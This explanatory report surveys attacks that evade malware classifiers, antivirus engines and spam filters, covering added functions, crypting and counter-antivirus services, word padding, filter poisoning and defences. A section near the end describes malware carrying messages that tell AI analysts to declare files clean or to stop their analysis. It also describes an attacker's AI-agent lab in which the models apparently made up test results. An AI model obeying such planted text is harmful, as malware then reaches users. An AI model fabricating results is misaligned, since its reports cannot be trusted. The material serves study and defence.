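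The attack evaded three research classifiers 85% to 100% of the time, using each classifier's score as feedback. For two of them, changing the program in one place was usually enough. The third averages information over all the functions in a program, so the attack had to add thousands of functions to move the average far enough.

To check that the malware still worked, the researchers ran samples of the original and altered files in a sandbox and compared their requests to Windows. Between 86% and 97% of the altered files behaved like the originals. Some of the others probably failed because they read data from a fixed position in their own file, and the additions had moved that data.

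The researchers then scanned 5,029 of the altered files with four antivirus engines, installed in April 2026. They did the same with files from MalGuise, an earlier attack that rearranges code without adding functions. The table shows the share of altered files that each engine failed to flag.

| Attack | Bitdefender | Microsoft Defender | Norton | ClamAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomCall | 14.3% | 18.3% | 17.1% | 74.3% |
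| MalGuise | 15.5% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 74.8% |

Bitdefender, Defender and Norton are commercial products that combine several detection methods, while ClamAV is an open-source engine that relies on signatures. *PhantomCall* attributes ClamAV's high rate to the alterations breaking up the byte patterns it scans for. But the results include no scan of the unaltered files, so for each of the four engines, some of the misses may not be due to the attack.

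Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, tested many more products, though in less detail. They ran five existing attack tools on two collections of Windows malware and kept the best altered version of each file. Their main target was EMBER, a research classifier from 2018. Of the files EMBER had originally detected, 98.4% evaded it after being altered in one collection, and 92.2% did in the other.

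The team also submitted a subset of the files to VirusTotal, which scans each file with about 70 antivirus engines. They looked separately at ten products that had done well in a recent independent test. Most of these resisted the attacks well, though a few were less resilient. Altered files from most of the tools got past some of the other engines fairly consistently.

### Why laboratory and product figures differ

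One reason is that the research classifiers are easier targets. EMBER flagged only 42.1% of the unaltered malware in the first collection, while its 2024 successor flagged 97.6%. Košťál and Jureček's tools had relatively little success against the newer version. A high evasion rate against the old model is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on current classifiers, let alone complete products.

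A product can also use evidence that the attack doesn't change. *PhantomCall* alters the structure of a program but keeps its original code and text, which a commercial engine can still recognise. Adding functions helped greatly against the research classifiers that examine function graphs, where MalGuise sometimes failed almost completely, but the two attacks did about equally well against the commercial engines.

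The altered files in these tests were also designed to fool research models, so the product figures mostly measure how well the attacks transfer. The developers of AMG, one of the tools Košťál and Jureček used, had found that it evaded EMBER 53.84% of the time but commercial products only 2.31% of the time on average. Random changes evaded the products more often, at 11.65%, so training an attack against a different classifier from the one it will face can apparently be worse than not training it at all.

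Attackers who target the product itself can do far better. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average evasion rate of 83.78% against the file scanners of 11 real antivirus products. The 14% to 18% from PhantomCall is for files prepared against a research model and then tried on a product without being adapted to it, so it is not an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve.

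Other features of the tests could have made the figures too high or too low. The scans in the PhantomCall study examined only the files, so a full product might have stopped some of the malware once it started running. Košťál and Jureček note that the engines on VirusTotal may be set up differently from the versions customers install, for instance without cloud-based behavioural analysis. They also didn't check whether their altered files still worked, and if some were broken, the tests overstate the threat.

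None of these experiments tested what happens after the first success, when a vendor has time to study the altered files and respond, as Cylance did. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos's AI team, argued on Twitter in 2022 that calculating the changes takes less effort than building a tool whose output is varied and carries no obvious mark of its origin, because analysts will look for one.

PhantomCall's own tests of simple detection rules support Berlin's point. A rule that flagged program code in an unusual part of the file caught every altered file, but it also flagged 9.5% of 6,867 harmless programs, which is far too many for a product. Another rule, which flagged a telltale structure in the added functions, caught 99.9% of the altered files and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

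A modified version of the attack brought the second rule's detection rate down to 10.5%. *PhantomCall* treats this as a defeat for the rule, but the modification also cut the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 50.7% against the classifier that took thousands of added functions to evade. A rule that forces an attacker to use a weaker attack may be worth having even if it no longer catches many files.

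### Training on altered malware

Adversarial training works for malware classifiers much as it does for image classifiers. McFadden and colleagues ran 15 rounds of it, each time attacking the newly trained detector and adding the files that evaded it to the training data for the next round. They gave the attacker full access to the detector to simulate the worst case. Their attack had almost always succeeded against the original detectors, but it succeeded against the retrained ones only 9.9% of the time on average. A different attack, not used in the training, succeeded 16.3% of the time.

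They measured the effect of adversarial training with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that catches half the malware and is right in half of its alarms scores 50. In the first month of testing, adversarial training lowered the average score from 80.4 to 74.8. Over three years, the average was slightly higher with adversarial training (29.5) than without it (26.7), perhaps because the altered files resembled some of the later malware. Both three-year scores are very low because an Android detector quickly goes out of date if nobody retrains it.

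The protection depended heavily on the attacker using harmless code that the detectors had seen in training. In another experiment, the team trained detectors with only half of their collection of harmless code. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who could use the whole collection succeeded 91.3% of the time. A real attacker can borrow code from millions of harmless apps, so a defender cannot expect to cover them all in training.

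Repeated retraining helps with both problems. The researchers updated the detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps, together with freshly altered malware. This raised the three-year F1 score to 49.0 and kept the success rate of a full-access attack at 0.6%. The attackers in this test kept the strategy they learned at the start, but a real attacker would also adapt.

A lighter form of adversarial training was much less effective against *PhantomCall*. After further training on 300 altered and 300 harmless files, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 26.3% against one classifier, but only from 99.9% to 81.0% and from 97.1% to 82.7% against the other two. Evading those two took longer, though, and required changes at more places in each program.

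Altered malware can badly weaken a classifier if it enters the training data labelled as harmless. In a poisoning experiment, Košťál and Jureček added such files to a classifier's training set. The files made up only 0.5% of the data, but the evasion rate against the resulting classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. A company that automatically retrains on files its own product has passed as harmless could have this problem even if nobody attacks its training process directly.

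### Several detectors in sequence

The usual ways of saving time can undo much of the resistance to evasion that should come from running several kinds of detector. Ponte and colleagues built a system with 236 signatures, a static classifier and a behavioural classifier, and tested 37 versions of it. They set each version to wrongly flag about 1% of harmless files.

In the most robust version, every file that the first two stages had not flagged went on to the behavioural stage. Harmless files therefore always went through the entire process, and the average time per file was at least four seconds. At that speed, checking 100,000 files one after another would take more than four and a half days.

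The faster versions used two thresholds to avoid most of this work. In the version that was fastest to train, the static classifier accepted a file as harmless if it estimated the chance of malware at below about 3.7%, and flagged it if the estimate was above 96.3%. Only files in between went on to the behavioural stage. This version detected about 96% of ordinary malware and was roughly ten times as fast as the most robust one.

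It was also much easier to attack. An attacker who got the static estimate below 3.7% avoided the behavioural stage, and altered files that did reach that stage almost always passed. To save time, the researchers had trained the behavioural classifier only on files that the static one was unsure about. That left 3,373 recordings, compared with 67,611 for the robust version.

In the robust version, signatures alone stopped about 75% of the altered files when the attacker didn't know them, partly because borrowed harmless content sometimes matched a signature by accident. When the attacker knew the signatures and could avoid them, the signatures stopped only about 25%. Many products store signatures on the customer's computer, where a determined attacker can extract them.

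The attacks in this study altered only what the first two stages examine, and the researchers did not adjust the attacks using verdicts from the complete system. An attacker who also disguised the program's behaviour would probably do better. Even failed attacks made more work for the defender, because the altered files were larger and more of them needed the slow behavioural analysis. Ponte and colleagues suggest that someone might exploit this to overload a detection service.

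### Scores that added content cannot lower

The Cylance bypass and the Android attacks both depend on harmless content cancelling out suspicious content. A monotone classifier prevents this because adding a feature can never lower its score.

Suppose an app has three suspicious features, each worth +1, and the classifier flags anything that scores above zero. An ordinary linear classifier might give some harmless features a weight of −0.5. An attacker who adds seven of them lowers the score from 3 to −0.5, and the app passes. A monotone classifier allows no negative weights, so adding features can't bring the score below 3.

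This protection also makes it harder to clear legitimate apps. A messaging app may have the same three suspicious features because it also reads contacts and sends texts. An ordinary classifier can lower the app's score based on its other features, but a monotone one can't, so the operator has to accept a false alarm or raise the threshold and miss more malware.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tried to reduce this drawback with a detector called MalSets. It converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keeps only the highest value in each position across the lists. Adding harmless features can't lower these values, and the last step, which turns them into a score, uses only positive weights, so the score can't fall either. The earlier steps can be as flexible as those in an ordinary neural network, whereas older designs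 restricted every step.

MalSets can also use features it has never seen before, because a language model converts each feature's name into numbers. Most Android detectors work from a fixed list, often of 10,000 features, and ignore everything else. In the dataset that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not appeared in the training year.

The team tested the detectors on 30 months of apps, retraining them every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The table shows F1 scores on unaltered apps for four types of detector, first for the ordinary version and then for the monotone one.

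| Type of detector | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 |

None of five attacks evaded any of the monotone detectors, even though the attackers could make up to 100 additions to each app and the strongest attack had full knowledge of the model. That attack evaded the ordinary version of MalSets 96.5% of the time. Making MalSets monotone lowered its F1 score by about a fifth, but it still did slightly better than the ordinary decision trees and the standard neural network. The F1 score doesn't separate extra false alarms from missed malware, a difference that would matter a great deal to an antivirus company.

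Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attackers add content. If nobody does, the ordinary version is better, at 48.1 against 38.4 for the monotone version, MalSets. Herzog and colleagues also tested the detectors with every malicious app altered, retraining them on the altered apps. MalSets stayed at 38.4, while the ordinary version fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep the altered apps from being chosen for labelling. With monthly retraining, then, an ordinary detector can recover much of what it loses, and the monotone version scores higher only when attacks are very common.

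The guarantee covers only added content. It doesn't help if an attacker removes or disguises suspicious features, or poisons the training data. A monotone classifier with suitable features might have stopped the Cylance bypass, because the malware's own content was still in the file for the classifier to count. It would do much less against the method that won the 2020 contest, which encodes the malware and so hides that content from the classifier.

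## What malware authors do and pay to avoid detection

The method that won the 2020 contest is similar to crypting, a service that criminals already sell to each other. A crypting service typically encrypts the customer's malware and attaches a small loader, which decrypts the malware in memory when the file runs. The malware works as before, but the file's bytes are different, so signatures for the old version no longer match.

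The customer still needs to know whether the new file will get past antivirus products. They could check it on VirusTotal, but VirusTotal shares information with security companies, which might then detect the file before the attack starts. Criminals therefore use counter-antivirus services, which run a file through many antivirus engines and promise not to share it. If too many engines flag the file, the customer can crypt it again and check again.

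### Scan4You's prices and customers

The best-documented of these services is Scan4You, which opened in 2009 and went offline in May 2017. The security company Trend Micro watched it for five years and shared its findings with the FBI. According to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, customers could check malware against more than 35 antivirus engines. A single scan cost 15 cents, and $30 a month bought 100,000 scans.

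Trend Micro estimates that Scan4You earned about $15,000 a month in 2013 and perhaps two or three times as much later. Even the highest estimate would take only 1,500 monthly subscriptions to reach. The service had at least thousands of users at its height, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, so many of them probably bought just a few scans. The operators had to keep around 40 antivirus programs up to date and stop them from reporting to their makers. Several smaller services resold Scan4You's scans. Scan4You's two administrators also had ties to a pharmaceutical spam gang and to banking malware, which can pay much better.

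One customer tested malware that criminals later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States, which cost one retailer about $292 million. Another developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected over 11 million computers and caused more than $500 million in fraud losses. Citadel's developer built Scan4You into the toolkit so that its users could check their files without visiting the website. These losses show that $30 a month was a trivial expense for the most successful customers, but not how much the scanning itself was worth, because it was only one step in each crime.

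### Feedback without consequences

A private checking service gives malware authors quick, truthful answers about whether a file is detected, which many deployed systems don't. If the file is detected, they change it and try again. The detection has no consequences because the antivirus vendor never hears of it.

This makes an attack much cheaper. In the earlier example of a 328-query attack, nearly all of the $244 cost came from the 244 flagged queries. At Scan4You's prices, 328 single scans would have cost about $49, or about 10 cents' worth of a monthly subscription, however many the engines flagged. The 20 tries per app that McFadden and colleagues allowed their Android attack would have cost $3 as single scans.

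These scans still give incomplete feedback, because they have the same gaps as the laboratory scans of altered malware. A clean result can also go out of date with the vendor's next update.

Scan4You's customers also had less privacy than they thought. Besides scanning files, the service checked whether security products already blocked a web address, and it sent those requests to Trend Micro's servers. Malware authors usually ran this check just before starting a campaign. Trend Micro could therefore often block the addresses before the criminals could use them, according to its *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*.

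A criminal group can avoid trusting an outsider by building its own system. Rove Digital, an Estonian group that made money from fake ad clicks, already had one in 2009. But a group that builds its own must also do all the maintenance that made Scan4You such a poor business.

### What the arrests and seizures achieved

A federal jury in Virginia convicted Ruslans Bondars, one of the two administrators, in May 2018 after a five-day trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*. The judge later sentenced him to 14 years in prison and put the losses at $20.5 billion. The British owner of reFUD.me, one of the resellers, got two years. Police also pursued customers of checking and crypting services, making six arrests and interviewing 36 people in an operation that Europol announced in June 2017.

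The arrests in the Scan4You case immediately cut the number of new domain names that the service checked with Trend Micro to zero on 9 May 2017. Trend Micro expected the users to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major rival still online, but saw no significant growth there and concluded that most of them had stopped using public checking services.

The evidence for that conclusion is fairly thin. Trend Micro could count only checks of web addresses, not of files, and its published figures for the rival end in June 2017. These figures would not include anyone who waited a few months, built a private system or chose a service that kept its requests away from Trend Micro. They also don't show whether less malware got through.

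Demand for such services certainly continued. On 27 May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck, which CyberScoop (2025) describes as a large-scale service of the same kind. They also seized three crypting sites at the same time, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the operation hit both the testing and crypting sides of the trade. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites sold and linked email addresses and other data to known ransomware groups.

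In its announcement, the department gave no prices or customer numbers and mentioned no arrests. If there were none, the operators could in principle start again under another name. Imprisoning Bondars removed an experienced operator for years, but others still offered the same service.

### The expensive part of evasion

Crypting illustrates Konstantin Berlin's point that producing varied output with no recognisable mark takes more effort than the optimisation. If a service gives every customer the same loader, an antivirus company that learns to recognise it can flag all the customers' files, whatever malware they contain. The seller therefore has to keep changing the loader, and customers have to return repeatedly.

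The prices support part of his argument, because trial and error was so cheap that few criminals would have needed a mathematical method to save queries. The Justice Department's accounts of Scan4You and AVCheck describe customers who bought disguises for their malware and tested them. Nothing in those accounts suggests that customers calculated gradients or trained substitute models.

But the argument is also about relative cost, and the Justice Department's statements don't include a price for crypting to compare with the 15-cent scan. The scan price also excludes the customer's own work. Scan4You could charge so little partly because thousands of users shared the cost of its machines.

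Berlin's second point, which Apruzzese and colleagues also quote, is that adversarial examples are not a priority because so many common attacks already get past detection. This may explain the criminals' behaviour better than the cost of engineering does. It also makes his first point less reassuring, because criminals would have little reason not to adopt optimisation if it really is cheap and simple disguises stopped working.

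For now, malware authors have other simple ways to avoid detection, such as making a file look trustworthy. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fake recipe program that reached more than 50 organisations. Its digital signature, issued to a named company, at first kept static detection from flagging it. Other checks blocked it, partly because programs signed by that company were rare on the customers' machines.

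### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Security companies increasingly use language models to explain or classify suspicious code. Malware authors can target these models by adding text that has no effect when the program runs but that a model may mistake for an instruction. Printed commands exploit the same weakness in experimental cars.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early sample uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. Its author named it Skynet and included a message telling AI models to drop their task and report that they had found no malware. The message failed against both models Check Point tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The rest of the program looked unfinished, and it may have been only an experiment.

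Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces the practice of putting messages to AI tools in malware to a script from January 2025 whose opening comment, addressed to AI tools, described the file as harmless. Over the next 15 months, at least four other actors copied the comment word for word into nine more scripts. Fetterman, who works at Cisco's security research group Talos, found 84 samples from four malware families that contain some form of message to AI tools. The best techniques got the result the attacker wanted in about 35% of test runs.

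Some later versions try to stop the analysis instead of changing the verdict. In September 2026, ESET's *GuardBreaker* described a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a decoy request on a forbidden subject, apparently to make the model refuse to read further. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* reported that a Mac backdoor linked to North Korea carried 38 fake system messages about errors and expired sessions. These attacks succeed only if the surrounding system treats an unfinished analysis as a clean result. A system that sends such files to a person would take longer but would not miss the malware.

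The choice of model matters too. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare reports adding reassuring notes to 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive, and showing them to seven models. A moderate number of notes reduced one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. With far more notes, some models treated the notes as a warning sign and their detection rates recovered. File size mattered more than the notes, because all the models did badly when a few malicious lines were in a very large file of ordinary code.

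A success rate of 35% would be poor for a crypting service, but adding a comment costs almost nothing. The main drawback for the attacker is that the comment can give the file away. Fetterman points out that it has to be readable for the model, so a scanner can find it too. A simple search would catch the nine scripts that reused the same comment, but catching new wording would require a broader rule, perhaps one that looks for any text addressed to an AI. Such a rule might also flag harmless files, such as security researchers' test samples.

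### Language models and the cost of a new variant

Language models could also make disguising malware cheaper, since they can write and test the code. The clearest example is a private testing lab that Sophos uncovered and linked to a ransomware group. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), the operator used several AI agents, coordinated by one that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The agents read published security research, picked out evasion techniques, prepared test machines, ran experiments and reported the results.

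One machine ran Sophos's product, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had no such protection, for comparison. The products also watch what a program does, so the lab could give feedback that a file-scanning service cannot. The lab's software had nearly 80 modules for testing more than 70 techniques. This is close to the kind of varied tool that Berlin considered expensive, and the agents evidently did much of the work.

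The lab's documentation claimed that the modules became more successful with repeated testing, but the test data Sophos recovered did not support this. Sophos suspects the models made some of it up. If so, the operator lost the main benefit of private testing, which is knowing which malware gets past detection. The operator also failed to keep the project secret. Sophos found it after an unusual machine in a customer's environment triggered alerts about files from a testing directory.

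Unit 42 examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on its customers' computers, and its products detected all 12. Seven of these were versions of the FunkSec ransomware, all compiled within six days. Unit 42 takes this pace as a sign that a language model helped. That is plausible, since other researchers also think a model wrote part of FunkSec, but a programmer working alone can easily compile seven versions in a week. A crypting service can also make many different-looking copies without a language model.

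The customer data in that study end in June 2025, more than a year before publication, so they provide little evidence about newer models. They also come from the company whose products detected the malware, and any malware those products missed would be hard to count.

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 38 customer cases connected to AI, most of them between July 2025 and June 2026. In 35 of them, the attackers abused the names or software of AI companies, mostly through fake installers. Only three involved attackers who used AI to build their tools, or appeared to, and a person remained in charge each time. The count of three is probably too low, because a program written with a model's help may show no sign of it.

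In one of the three cases, Sophos could follow the work in a public code repository, where a person and Claude had built a remote-control program over several days. They removed some recognisable marks by replacing revealing names in the code with blander ones, but Sophos's behavioural detection still flagged the program as soon as it reached a monitored computer. In another case, a ransomware attack, the model may have introduced a recognisable mark. The attackers' scripts contained wordy comments explaining each step, which people who write disguised malware rarely leave in. The ransomware also encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim could not read the demand.

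## Email spam filters, from added words to hidden text

Spammers were already using a trick by 2004 that resembles the Cylance bypass, which added a video game's text to malware. They added harmless words to their messages until the spam filter's score fell below its threshold. The email still works with the extra words, and a spammer can hide them from the reader.

### How a filter adds up words

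Popular early spam filters such as SpamBayes and POPFile used naive Bayes. In training, the filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. To score a new message, it starts with the odds that any incoming email is spam. For each word in the message, it then multiplies those odds by the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail.

Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1, and the filter blocks anything above 9 to 1. A message contains "pills", which is 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, "discount" (5 times) and "order" (1.5 times). The odds are 20 × 5 × 1.5 = 150 to 1, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds "meeting", which is 4 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, "attached" (2.5 times) and "thanks" (twice). These words divide the odds by 20, to 7.5 to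 1, so the message passes.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log odds = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

A naive Bayes filter is a linear classifier with a fixed weight for each word. It is "naive" because it treats every word as independent evidence. It multiplies the words' separate ratios, so it does not account for how odd it is to find an offer of pills in a message about a meeting.

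Filters also differ in how they treat repeated words. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains that SpamBayes counts a word once per message, while POPFile counts every repetition, and shows how to exploit POPFile's method to get spam delivered. In the example above, if the spammer wrote "meeting" three times, a filter that counts every repetition would divide the odds by 64, which would be enough without adding any other word.

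### Filtering as a game with costs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter, and accounts for the sales the spammer loses by padding a message. In the main experiment, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one for each added word. The spammer's best strategy is to add the most effective words first, stop as soon as the message passes, and give up if it would take more than 20 words. The filter gains a point for each correct decision and loses one for each missed spam message. For each legitimate message it blocks, it loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the version of the game.

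Dalvi and colleagues then designed a filter that takes the spammer's strategy into account. For each incoming message x′, it works out which spam messages x the spammer would have turned into exactly that message:

P(x′ | spam, after changes) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

When a spammer adds as few words as possible, the disguised message scores just below the spam threshold, and removing any one of the added words would push it back above. The new filter treats messages with this pattern as more likely to be spam.

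The team tested both filters on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The table shows how much spam each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message carried a 10-point penalty.

| What the spammer changes | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
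| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Added words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but the new filter recovered almost all of the lost performance. Under this attack, the new filter wrongly blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter but less effective against the ordinary filter.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the spammer knows the filter's exact weights but doesn't know that it has been redesigned, and that the filter's designer knows how undesirable each change is to the spammer. A spammer could avoid the pattern that the new filter detects by adding a few more words than necessary.

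Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and it never stabilized. When spammers use a harmless word heavily, the filter learns to associate it with spam, so they drop it. Once the word is rare in spam again, the filter starts to classify it as harmless, and the spammers go back to using it.

### How many words and how many tries

Real spammers don't know the filter's weights and have to guess them or find them by testing. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much work this takes. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which also gives each word a weight but chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes.

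Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Words common in ordinary English helped, but it usually took more than 1,000 of them to get a typical blocked message through. The best guesses were words common in sources such as news articles but rare in spam. Anyone can find such words by comparing public collections of text.

A spammer with an account behind the filter can do better by sending test messages and checking which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek's method first finds a message that the filter only just blocks. If adding a single word gets this message through, the filter must count that word as harmless. A longer version also ranks the words by strength. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

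| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses, no testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First harmless words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest harmless words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but it was much easier to fool once the attacker could test words. It gave a few words very large weights, so finding those words helped the attacker a lot.

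Whether the testing is worthwhile depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million emails delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

A spammer may want to get one particular message past a filter while changing it as little as possible. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) proved that if the filter is linear and based on which words are present, the spammer can always find a version that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes by sending test messages. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of words, so the search is feasible even when trying every combination is not. In their experiments, the version found never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes.

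When the attacker considered 23,000 dictionary words, the search against the maximum entropy filter still took a median of 119,000 tests and changed a median of 10 words. Limiting the search to the 1,000 most common words cut the median to about 10,000 tests but required two more changed words. These medians exclude the runs in which the search failed to get started, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

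Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, their attacks reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After they retrained the filters on spam containing the added words, both blocked about as much of the attacked spam as they had originally blocked of ordinary spam. But the spammer in this test kept using the same list of words. In practice, retraining helps until spammers find new words, so its benefit depends on whether the operator can retrain faster than spammers can find them.

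### Training mail that damages the filter

Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the filter, because they can send it mail to learn from. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes tests in which spam padded with common words ended up in the training data. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The filter had learned to associate ordinary words with spam, so it blocked more legitimate mail.

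Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), turned this effect into a deliberate attack on SpamBayes. The attacker sends emails containing a huge number of ordinary words. The recipient's system correctly labels these emails as spam and trains on them, so the attacker doesn't need to get any message mislabelled.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Before a correction for rare words, the score is

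word score = spam frequency / (spam frequency + legitimate frequency)

where each frequency is the share of training messages of that kind that contain the word. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the name of a project appears in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, which strongly suggests legitimate mail. After 101 attack emails containing the name, it appears in 111 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.52. The name no longer helps the message that contains it. A word that is ten times as common in both kinds of mail would rise only from 0.09 to 0.16, so the attack does most damage to the less common words that mark someone's genuine correspondence.

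Nelson and colleagues tested the attack with training sets of 10,000 messages. Their most practical version used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and misspellings that dictionaries leave out. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. However, the attack emails contained roughly three times as many words as all the other training mail together, so a limit on message size would make the attack much harder.

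A more selective version tries to stop one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, including the names of the competitor and its products. When the attacker sent 300 emails and correctly guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the target messages. This percentage is approximate because there were only 20 targets.

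Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The more successful one tests each new message before training on it. The system trains one small filter with the message and another without it, then compares how well they classify 50 other emails. Each message from the broad attack caused an average of at least 6.8 additional errors on legitimate mail, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4. A cut-off between these two numbers caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. The defence failed against the selective attack, because that attack's damage appears only when the targeted message arrives.

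The other defence adjusts the thresholds to match the filter's current scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then labelled almost all spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort through it themselves.

A spammer who sells pills gains little from making one company's filter useless, and contributing 1% of a very large provider's training mail would take an enormous number of messages. The selective attack makes more sense for a business rival, who has one target and could win a contract.

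### Scores in the message headers

A filter can also reveal its weights through the information it attaches to each email. Proofpoint, a commercial email security product, put scores in the email headers, technical lines that mail programs normally hide. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the US government's entry on the flaw, an attacker could collect these scores, build a copy of the classifier from them and use it to write emails that scored well.

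An attacker learns much more from a numerical score than from a verdict. If two messages differ by one word and their scores differ by six points, the attacker knows roughly how much that word affects the score. A verdict changes only if the word pushes the message across the threshold, which is why Lowd and Meek needed thousands of tests. The attacker can then use the copy as the substitute model in a transfer attack and test drafts on it, so Proofpoint never sees them.

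PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reports that researchers at Silent Break Security used their copy of the filter to get malicious emails past the live system. They presented the work at the DerbyCon hacking conference in 2019, according to the vulnerability database AVID. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a low severity rating of 3.7 out of 10. Such ratings measure direct damage to a system, and reading the filter's scores causes none. The harm comes later, if a recipient opens an email that the filter would otherwise have stopped.

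Removing or encrypting the scores in outgoing headers would stop attackers from using them. Administrators who use the scores to find out why a message was blocked would then need another way to look them up.

### Look-alike letters and invisible text

A spammer can also disguise a suspicious word instead of outweighing it. In a talk reported in Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote POPFile, discussed spellings such as "V1agra", which people understand easily but a simple word filter may not recognise. Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems, allows many more disguises because some Greek and Cyrillic letters look identical to Latin ones.

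A filter with a fixed vocabulary treats an altered word as an unknown one. To address this, Google researchers released RETVec, a text-processing model, in 2023. It encodes each word from its characters and is trained on deliberately misspelled words, so a word and its altered forms get similar numerical representations. A classifier that uses these representations can treat "V1agra" much like the correct spelling. Google reported that RETVec raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% and lowered its false-positive rate by 19.4%. Both figures are relative to the previous system, so they don't show how much spam still got through.

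Chiper and Ionescu (2025), in *Every Character Counts*, tested three small neural networks that also read email character by character. Swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting up to 10% of the characters weakened all three. Adversarial training with altered copies of 40% of the phishing emails made them considerably more robust. An attacker has less freedom than the test allowed, because recipients might notice 100 changes in a 1,000-character email.

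Another option is to repair the text before classifying it. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) used a spelling corrector and a program that splits run-together words. The best system correctly classified 94.26% of a set of emails newer than those used in training, but a filter that passed everything would have scored 83%, because five out of six of these emails were legitimate. Correcting the spelling can also remove evidence, because a misspelled company name is a reason for suspicion.

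Spammers can also exploit the difference between an email's code and what appears on the screen. Many emails use HTML, the language of web pages, which lets the sender make text invisible. In 2006, Virus Bulletin described spammers using HTML to hide telltale words from filters. In January 2025, Cisco's research group Talos reported that what it calls hidden text salting had become more common during the second half of 2024. In some emails, invisible characters separated the letters of a brand name, so the name looked normal to the reader but didn't match the word in the filter's list. Hidden French words led Microsoft's filter to label one English phishing email as French.

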